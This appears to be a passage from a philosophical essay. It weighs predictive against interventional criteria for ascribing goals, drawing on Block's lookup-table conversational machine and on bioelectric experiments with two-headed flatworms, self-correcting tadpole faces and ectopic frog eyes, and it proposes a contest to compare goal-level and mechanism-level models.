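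Changing a stored item is a better test of Block's machine than telling it something new. Suppose we want Aunt Bertha to believe that her nephew has moved to Leeds. If we told her, the machine would reply sensibly for the rest of the hour. With a real aunt, someone who knew enough about brains might change the belief directly, and her answers about trains, presents and Sunday lunch would all change together. The machine stores no such belief, so somebody would have to rewrite its individual entries. Even if only one opening remark in a million called for a different answer, correcting the machine's first replies would mean rewriting a billion entries.

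The goal-level model has led us to an intervention that isn't available. An operation on the Body's empty head would fail for a similar reason. To change Bertha's whole outlook at once, somebody would have had to persuade the programmers before they wrote the table, and they may now be as unreachable as the general.

### Who did the thinking?

In reply to Block, Dennett doubted that merely possible machines can teach us much about minds. If physicists found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of a magnet, he argued, they would have much more important things to worry about than what to call it, because their whole theory depends on the attraction and the alignment going together. He felt the same about a machine that passed every conversational test by looking up its answers. He also thought that, in our world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass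 such a test.

He also argued that looking up an answer needn't be a sign of mindlessness. A navigator who takes a book of precomputed trigonometric tables to sea is showing foresight. Dennett then imagined discovering that Oscar Wilde had lain awake most nights inventing witty replies and memorising them. We might admire Wilde less, but the jokes would still be his. Intelligent behaviour takes a lot of work, and Dennett thought it makes little difference when somebody does that work, so long as the results are ready when needed.

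This is a good answer to the claim that a table proves there is no intelligence involved. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that the machine has its own goals, because Wilde invented the jokes he told, while the machine only prints what Block's programmers invented. Dennett partly allowed for this, saying that inspecting the machine might leave us unsure *who* the intelligent agent was.

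Block's best example against the machine is a man called Jones, who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We could expose him by sending one grandmaster home, since he would then have no moves to copy. We can't expose Block's machine that way, because it needs nothing more from its programmers once they have finished it.

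*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, further conversation ought to reveal that lack. One obvious test is to keep typing after the hour is up, when the table runs out. Block answers that people can't continue for ever either, and that programmers could in principle prepare a table for a test of any fixed length.

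Dennett's criterion can cover more than conversation. He agreed with Skinner that the skin isn't a very important boundary, and he was willing to use evidence from inside it. If the range of circumstances includes changes to stored items, a model that gives Bertha beliefs and desires wrongly predicts that a single change can affect many answers. The machine then does worse by both the predictive and the intervention criterion, for the same reason. Because it still does very well in conversation, how far its predictive score falls depends on how much weight we give to each kind of test, so the results of the two criteria differ only in degree.

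Block disagrees with both in principle. He also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses this to control a robot. He doesn't think this computer is intelligent, even though the robot would behave exactly as you would. But changing the simulated nerve cells that store one of your beliefs would change many of the robot's responses at once, just as it would in you. Someone could also train the robot or argue with it. On either criterion we should ascribe goals to the simulation, and Levin holds that a self doesn't require any particular material. Block holds that the simulation might still not think, even though it can do everything you can do and change in every way you can.

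## Flatworm and tadpole experiments: does the control come from the goal model?

Levin's best evidence for the intervention criterion comes from interventions on living tissue that plainly work. Researchers in and around his laboratory have made flatworms grow a second head, watched tadpoles repair their deformed faces, and made frog embryos grow eyes on their guts. We can accept these results and still ask what led to each intervention, and whether someone who never mentioned goals could have thought of it.

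### Flatworms with two heads

A planarian flatworm can regrow its whole body from a piece of its middle. Levin thinks electricity partly controls what it regrows. Pumps and channels in a cell's outer membrane keep the inside at a different voltage from the outside, and neighbouring cells influence one another's voltage through connecting pores called gap junctions.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Three weeks after the cut, a quarter of the pieces had a head at each end, and most of the rest looked normal.

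Octanol washes out of a worm within a day, but its effect lasted longer. When the researchers cut both heads off the two-headed worms and put the remaining pieces in plain water, every piece grew two heads again. *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration* (2010) had already reported a lasting change of this kind. Surprisingly, nearly a quarter of the normal-looking worms, which researchers usually assume the drug has missed, also grew two heads when cut again in plain water.

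| Worm before the cut | Where it regrew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Octanol | 25% of nearly 600 had two heads, 72% looked normal, 3% had no eyes |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 23% of 155 had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 had two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Pump blocker | 1% of 100 had two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100% of 100 had two heads |
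| Two-headed | Pump blocker | 34% of 102 had one head |

Durant and colleagues looked for differences between the normal-looking worms and untreated ones. The genes they checked were active in the usual places, and dividing stem cells were distributed as usual. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed an electrical difference. In an untreated worm, cells at the head end are less negative inside than cells at the tail end. In the normal-looking worms that went on to grow two heads, cells at the tail end were also less negative than usual, at least in the outer layers that the dye could show.

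This suggested making the cells more negative with a drug that blocks an ion pump. About a third of the two-headed worms then grew back with one head, and those worms kept growing back with one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. On a goal-level model, this is like turning a thermostat's dial and then turning it back.

It is also the most likely of these experiments to have come partly from a goal-level model. Durant and colleagues set out to test whether voltage serves as a "pattern memory". Anyone who thinks a worm stores a plan of its body has a reason to ask whether that plan has changed in worms that still look normal.

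The other steps have less to do with goals. Biologists could already produce two-headed worms by silencing the gene β-catenin. According to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*, Marsh and Beams used electrical signals in the 1940s and 1950s to control which end of a flatworm became the head. Durant and colleagues quote T. H. Morgan, who had suggested much earlier that differences in electrical potential might explain why heads grow at one end, and that abnormal regrowth offered a way to test this. The pump blocker was an obvious drug to try because earlier experiments had shown that it suppresses heads.

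### A stored plan or a switch?

*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes voltage patterns as storing "rough anatomical setpoints". On this reading, octanol rewrites the worm's plan, and the cells then build what the new plan specifies. But Durant and colleagues also call the voltage pattern a "bistable" switch, which stays in either of two states until something pushes it into the other, and such a switch doesn't need a goal.

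For a simple example, let x stand for the voltage at the worm's rear, with +1 for head-like and −1 for tail-like, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

The rate is 0 at +1 and at −1, so x stays at either value. It moves to +1 from any value above 0 and to −1 from any value below 0. A drug that pushes x from −1 to just above 0 therefore causes a permanent change, even though the drug soon washes out. If octanol left the wounds with x values scattered around −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (figures chosen to fit), about a quarter would be above 0 and grow heads.

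Explaining the normal-looking worms requires a third lasting state, in which the worm has a tail but the tail's voltage is wrong, so the result of each new cut again depends on chance. A circuit with these three states can account for the whole table without comparing the worm's body with a plan.

The normal-looking worms fit this circuit better than they fit a stored plan. A boiler responds straight away when someone turns down the thermostat, but these worms kept a single head for up to eight weeks, until they were cut. Durant and colleagues define a worm's target as the anatomy that, once reached, makes growth and remodelling stop. By that definition, a worm that has stopped growing with one head has reached its target, so it is odd to say that its target has changed. A defender of the stored plan could answer that cells use the plan only at a wound, which may be true but makes the plan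 much more like a switch.

A grafting experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Suppose someone replaces one head of a two-headed worm with a tail from an untreated worm, and the join heals. If the worm works towards a two-headed plan, it should eventually reshape or reject the tail. If a switch determines whether a head or a tail grows, and operates only at a fresh wound, the tail should stay until the next cut.

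*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that the same pump blocker can leave ordinary worms with no head. The drug may therefore just make a head less likely at each wound, rather than restore a normal plan. Counting headless worms could test this. If a two-headed worm had the same, independent chance of losing each head, that chance would have to be about 22% to leave 34% of the worms with one head (2 × 0.22 × 0.78), and about 5% would lose both (0.22²). If the drug restored a one-headed plan, no worms should lose both heads.

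Even if there is a plan, octanol may have changed the cells' information rather than the plan. In the model that Durant and colleagues propose, a signal from the front of the worm normally prevents mistakes at the rear, and octanol interrupts it. A goal-level model could describe the cells at the rear wound as still trying to complete a one-headed worm, but without the information that there is a head at the other end. Octanol would then be more like the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor than like the dial.

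### Faces that repair themselves

In most of the tadpole experiments, researchers disturb an animal and watch whether it compensates, as when someone lights a stove in a room with a thermostat. *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, 2019) summarises the result that Levin usually cites, which he published with Vandenberg and Adams in 2012. In that earlier study, they disabled a proton pump in frog embryos, which gave the tadpoles a wide range of facial deformities, some of which later disappeared. *Bioelectric networks* describes the organs as moving "in novel paths" and over different distances, as needed, to produce a normal face.

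Pinet and colleagues asked whether tadpoles could also correct deformities with other causes. They used three drugs and a molecule that blocks cartilage formation, then scored the facial cartilage at several ages.

| Treatment | Measure | Younger tadpoles | Older tadpoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed | More than 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed | 24% | 12% |
| Cartilage blocker | Malformed to any degree | About 80% | 43% |
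| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed | 90–98% | 90–98% |

The thioridazine tadpoles improved most. Their nostrils were on average more than 10 degrees out of line at first and less than 3 degrees later. Some tadpoles with two misshapen eyes corrected one much better than the other. The tadpoles given ICI 118,551 often lacked pieces of cartilage, and Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but can't make missing parts.

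That explanation doesn't cover the effects of ivermectin, a drug that opens certain ion channels. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared it with thioridazine in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*. The faces of tadpoles given thioridazine mostly recovered, but the faces of those given ivermectin stayed deformed or got worse. One part of the lower jaw became more abnormal in every ivermectin tadpole. The experiment was run only once, with 24 to 30 animals per group.

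The claim that the cells are trying to build a normal face is compatible with at least three explanations of the ivermectin result. The drug may have changed the target, left the cells without information they need, or damaged their means of repair. Jones and colleagues found far fewer nerves than usual in the ivermectin tadpoles, which might support the second explanation. But a model that allows all three did not predict which faces would recover.

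We could test the first explanation against the others by moving an ivermectin-treated tadpole's eye slightly further out of place. If the cells now have an abnormal target, the eye should return to its earlier abnormal position. If they have lost the ability to repair a face, or can't detect the error, the eye should stay where the experimenter put it.

The recoveries support a goal-level model to some extent, because tadpoles with different deformities develop towards the same face. A goal-free model would have to explain this with local rules, such as that each piece of cartilage grows until it meets resistance from its neighbours. Jones and colleagues found that some muscles recovered while the cartilage beside them didn't, so a single correction for the whole face seems unlikely.

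However, these experiments don't provide a way to control the target, since nobody chose a new face and got a tadpole to build it. Someone using the goal-level model would leave a deformed tadpole alone to recover, which is a good idea after thioridazine but a bad one after ivermectin. Any biologist who kept the deformed tadpoles alive long enough would also have seen some of them improve.

### Eyes on the gut

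Shortly before a frog embryo's eyes form, two small patches of its future face become about 10 millivolts more negative than the cells around them. In *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, Pai, Aw and colleagues (2012) tested what this voltage difference does by removing it and then by trying to produce it elsewhere.

To remove the signal, the researchers injected embryos with genetic instructions for one of two unrelated channels, each of which makes the cells less negative. Eyes were malformed in 48% of the tadpoles given one channel and 46% of those given the other. To produce the signal elsewhere, the researchers gave four-cell embryos instructions for a defective potassium channel. About 20% of the tadpoles grew patches of extra eye tissue, such as a lens without a retina, and 7.5% grew a complete extra eye, in some cases on the gut.

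This was an advance in control. Biologists already knew that the gene Pax6 can make extra eyes form in frogs, but Pai and colleagues report that Pax6 alone can't do so outside the tissue that can normally form eyes.

The voltage works as a trigger. In the language of goals, we could say it gives gut cells false information about their location, and they respond as cells in the eye region would. The experimenter hasn't changed what any cell is trying to do. Physics Today's *bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* makes a similar point about tadpoles that regrew lost legs after a voltage change. The voltage contained no information about muscles or toes, and only prompted the cells to build something they could already build.

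A simple trigger can produce an elaborate result without a goal, as when one press of a button starts a dishwasher's whole programme. To test whether the cells are aiming at an eye, someone could remove half of an extra eye while it is forming and see whether the rest still forms a complete eye. The many isolated patches of lens are a reason to doubt that it would, since nothing obviously drives them to become complete eyes.

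Pai and colleagues didn't need a goal-level model to think of the experiment. They noticed the two patches in a survey of voltage in normal embryos, then asked whether the signal was necessary and sufficient, as developmental biologists routinely do with genes and chemicals.

### Are the drugs just bottom-up control?

Octanol blocks a pore, the pump blocker stops a pump, and the injected instructions change which ions cross a membrane. These all sound like ordinary bottom-up control. Levin replies that the particular channel hardly matters, because different channels give the same result if they produce the right voltage. He adds that people found these interventions by thinking at the higher level, and that those who thought only about molecules had not suggested them.

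The evidence for the first part of his reply is good. Pai and colleagues tried several structurally dissimilar channels, and most produced extra eyes. When they added a second channel that pushed the voltage the opposite way, the share of tadpoles with extra eye tissue fell from 20% to 2%. With a sodium channel, they got extra eyes at only one of four sodium concentrations, which suggests the voltage has to fall within a narrow range. In flatworms, too, *Physiological controls* reports that opening chloride channels can produce two heads, provided the chloride level in the water makes the cells less negative.

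We can partly calculate these effects. A channel that admits only chloride pulls a cell's voltage, in millivolts, towards

58 × log₁₀(chloride inside / chloride outside).

Pai and colleagues give chloride concentrations of 60 millimoles per litre inside a frog embryo's cells and 10.5 in the water, so the channel pulls the voltage towards +44 millivolts. If the concentrations are equal, it pulls the voltage towards 0, which is a weaker pull on a cell whose voltage is normally negative. When Pai and colleagues raised the chloride outside to about the level inside, the share of tadpoles with malformed eyes fell from 48% to 21%.

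So voltage is a better variable for an experimenter than a list of channels. But the formula is standard membrane physics and includes no goals. Similarly, a room's temperature depends on how much heat it receives, not on whether the heat comes from gas or electricity, and that doesn't give an electric fire without a thermostat a goal. The fact that different channels work shows that voltage is a coarse-grained cause, one that summarises many molecular details, but not that the cells compare their state with a target.

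The mechanism also includes steps after the voltage change. Extra eye tissue appeared in 17 of 72 tadpoles after one treatment, but in only 2 of 44 when Pai and colleagues also blocked the channels that let calcium into cells. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* is about a similar route in stem cells, from voltage to cell fate through calcium and a protein called mTOR. Pai and colleagues also found that voltage and Pax6 affect each other, and they suggest that the two form a stable feedback loop. Such a loop could also stay switched on without storing a plan.

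In the second part of his reply, Levin treats "higher level" and "goal level" as if they were the same. Voltage is at a higher level than channels, but a model made of voltages and switches is still at the mechanism level. Such models also lead to new experiments. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), including Levin, built a computer model of what determines which end of a flatworm grows the head. The model combined molecular and physiological processes, and when they tested its new predictions, they found that the nervous system helps determine which end it is.

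Levin wrote in 2022 that researchers can explore his hypotheses about voltage and anatomy without accepting his wider claims about minds. If so, the success of those hypotheses can't be strong evidence for the wider claims. To support the claim that tissue has goals under the intervention criterion, an experiment would have to use something that a voltage model leaves out. For example, researchers could train a tissue with a series of stimuli, or give cells a new target and then block their usual way of reaching it.

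It also matters who has repeated the work. Levin is an author of the flatworm study, the eye study and the original face study. Both later face studies came from Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory, which is separate from his but at the same university. Marsh and Beams's results support the claim that electricity can direct a flatworm's head, but not the claim about normal-looking worms with a hidden change. The hidden-change result most needs an independent repeat, because it has done the most to persuade people that a worm's plan can differ from its body.

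### Control without knowing which worm

Durant and colleagues can reliably turn a quarter of their worms into two-headed ones, but they can't predict which ones. Even two neighbouring pieces from the same worm may turn out differently. An untreated worm predictably regrows one head, whereas the uncertainty about each treated worm is 0.81 bits, by the formula used for noisy dots in Dennett's frames, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The intervention therefore gives the experimenter a new power over worms while making each worm harder to predict.

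The experimenter can even get a nearly certain result without better predictions. Two-headed worms stay two-headed, and about a quarter of the others change at each cut, so after n rounds the share with two heads is roughly

1 − 0.75ⁿ.

After eight rounds it would be 90%. That would take about six months, if the worms didn't become too small to cut.

The same drug gives even less predictable results in another flatworm. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that pieces of *Girardia dorotocephala* regrow heads shaped like those of different species. Researchers can cause the change, but they can't choose which head a given worm will grow.

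Both criteria compare models, and no model so far, whether it posits a stored plan or a switch, predicts which worms will change. So this case doesn't yet separate the criteria, even though it looks like the reverse of the historian who can predict a dead general but can't influence him. The criteria would disagree only if a goal-level model predicted worse than its rival and still led to better interventions.

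For a short time, the flatworms may have been a case where the goal-level model predicted poorly but helped researchers find an intervention. "It's trying to grow two heads" doesn't explain why 25% of the worms do so, and it is a poor description of the 75% that grow one. A table of how often each kind of worm changes predicts much better. But the idea of a stored plan may have prompted Durant and colleagues to recut the normal-looking worms, which produced the figures for the table. Once the table existed, the goal-level model lost its advantage, because the table also shows that recutting normal-looking worms produces more two-headed ones.

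Measuring voltage before the cut may allow better predictions. Durant and colleagues measured it in the normal-looking worms that later grew two heads, and all of them had a less negative tail. If the treated worms that regrow one head have normal tails, a dye test before the cut would identify which ones will grow two. If every treated worm has the same abnormal voltage, then voltage only determines the probability of growing two heads. Testing a few hundred treated worms before cutting them could show which is true. A successful test would greatly improve prediction without adding a new way to change a worm.

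### A fair contest

Levin's experiments lack an advance record of what people with competing views would have suggested, and a contest could provide one. Contestants might try to turn two-headed flatworms into worms that grow back with one head, and keep doing so through two more cuts. The result to beat is the pump blocker's 34%.

Some teams would have to describe the worm in terms of its targets and information. The others could use genes, voltages and circuits with several stable states, but not targets. The second group must be allowed to consider voltage because, if they were limited to single molecules, any advantage the first group gained from considering voltage would look like an advantage of considering goals.

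All the teams would start with the same published results, drugs and budget. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* describes the main types of experiment that any useful model has to reproduce, and reproducing them would make a good entrance test. Each team would then submit ten sealed proposals, with a forecast of how many worms each would change. An outside laboratory would test every proposal on 100 worms without knowing which team it came from. With groups of that size, the difference between success rates of 50% and 34% would be a little over two standard errors, so the laboratory could detect an improvement that large but not a much smaller one.

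Levin's ratio does not specify how to weigh success against effort and materials, so the judges would need to decide this beforehand. They should count each team's working hours and failed proposals as well as its materials, because a goal-level model is supposed to save people from a long search.

Skill is harder to equalise. If one brilliant biologist joined the goal-level side, that side might win even if its model were no better. The organisers could assign researchers to sides at random, use several teams on each side, and have everyone switch sides for a second task, such as getting ivermectin tadpoles to repair their faces.

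The sealed proposals would show which interventions only one side proposed, and the forecasts would let us score prediction separately from control. If the goal-level teams forecast badly but proposed the treatments that worked best, Dennett's criterion and Levin's would clearly conflict. If both sides proposed much the same voltage changes, the contest would give us no reason to ascribe a goal to the worm's cells.
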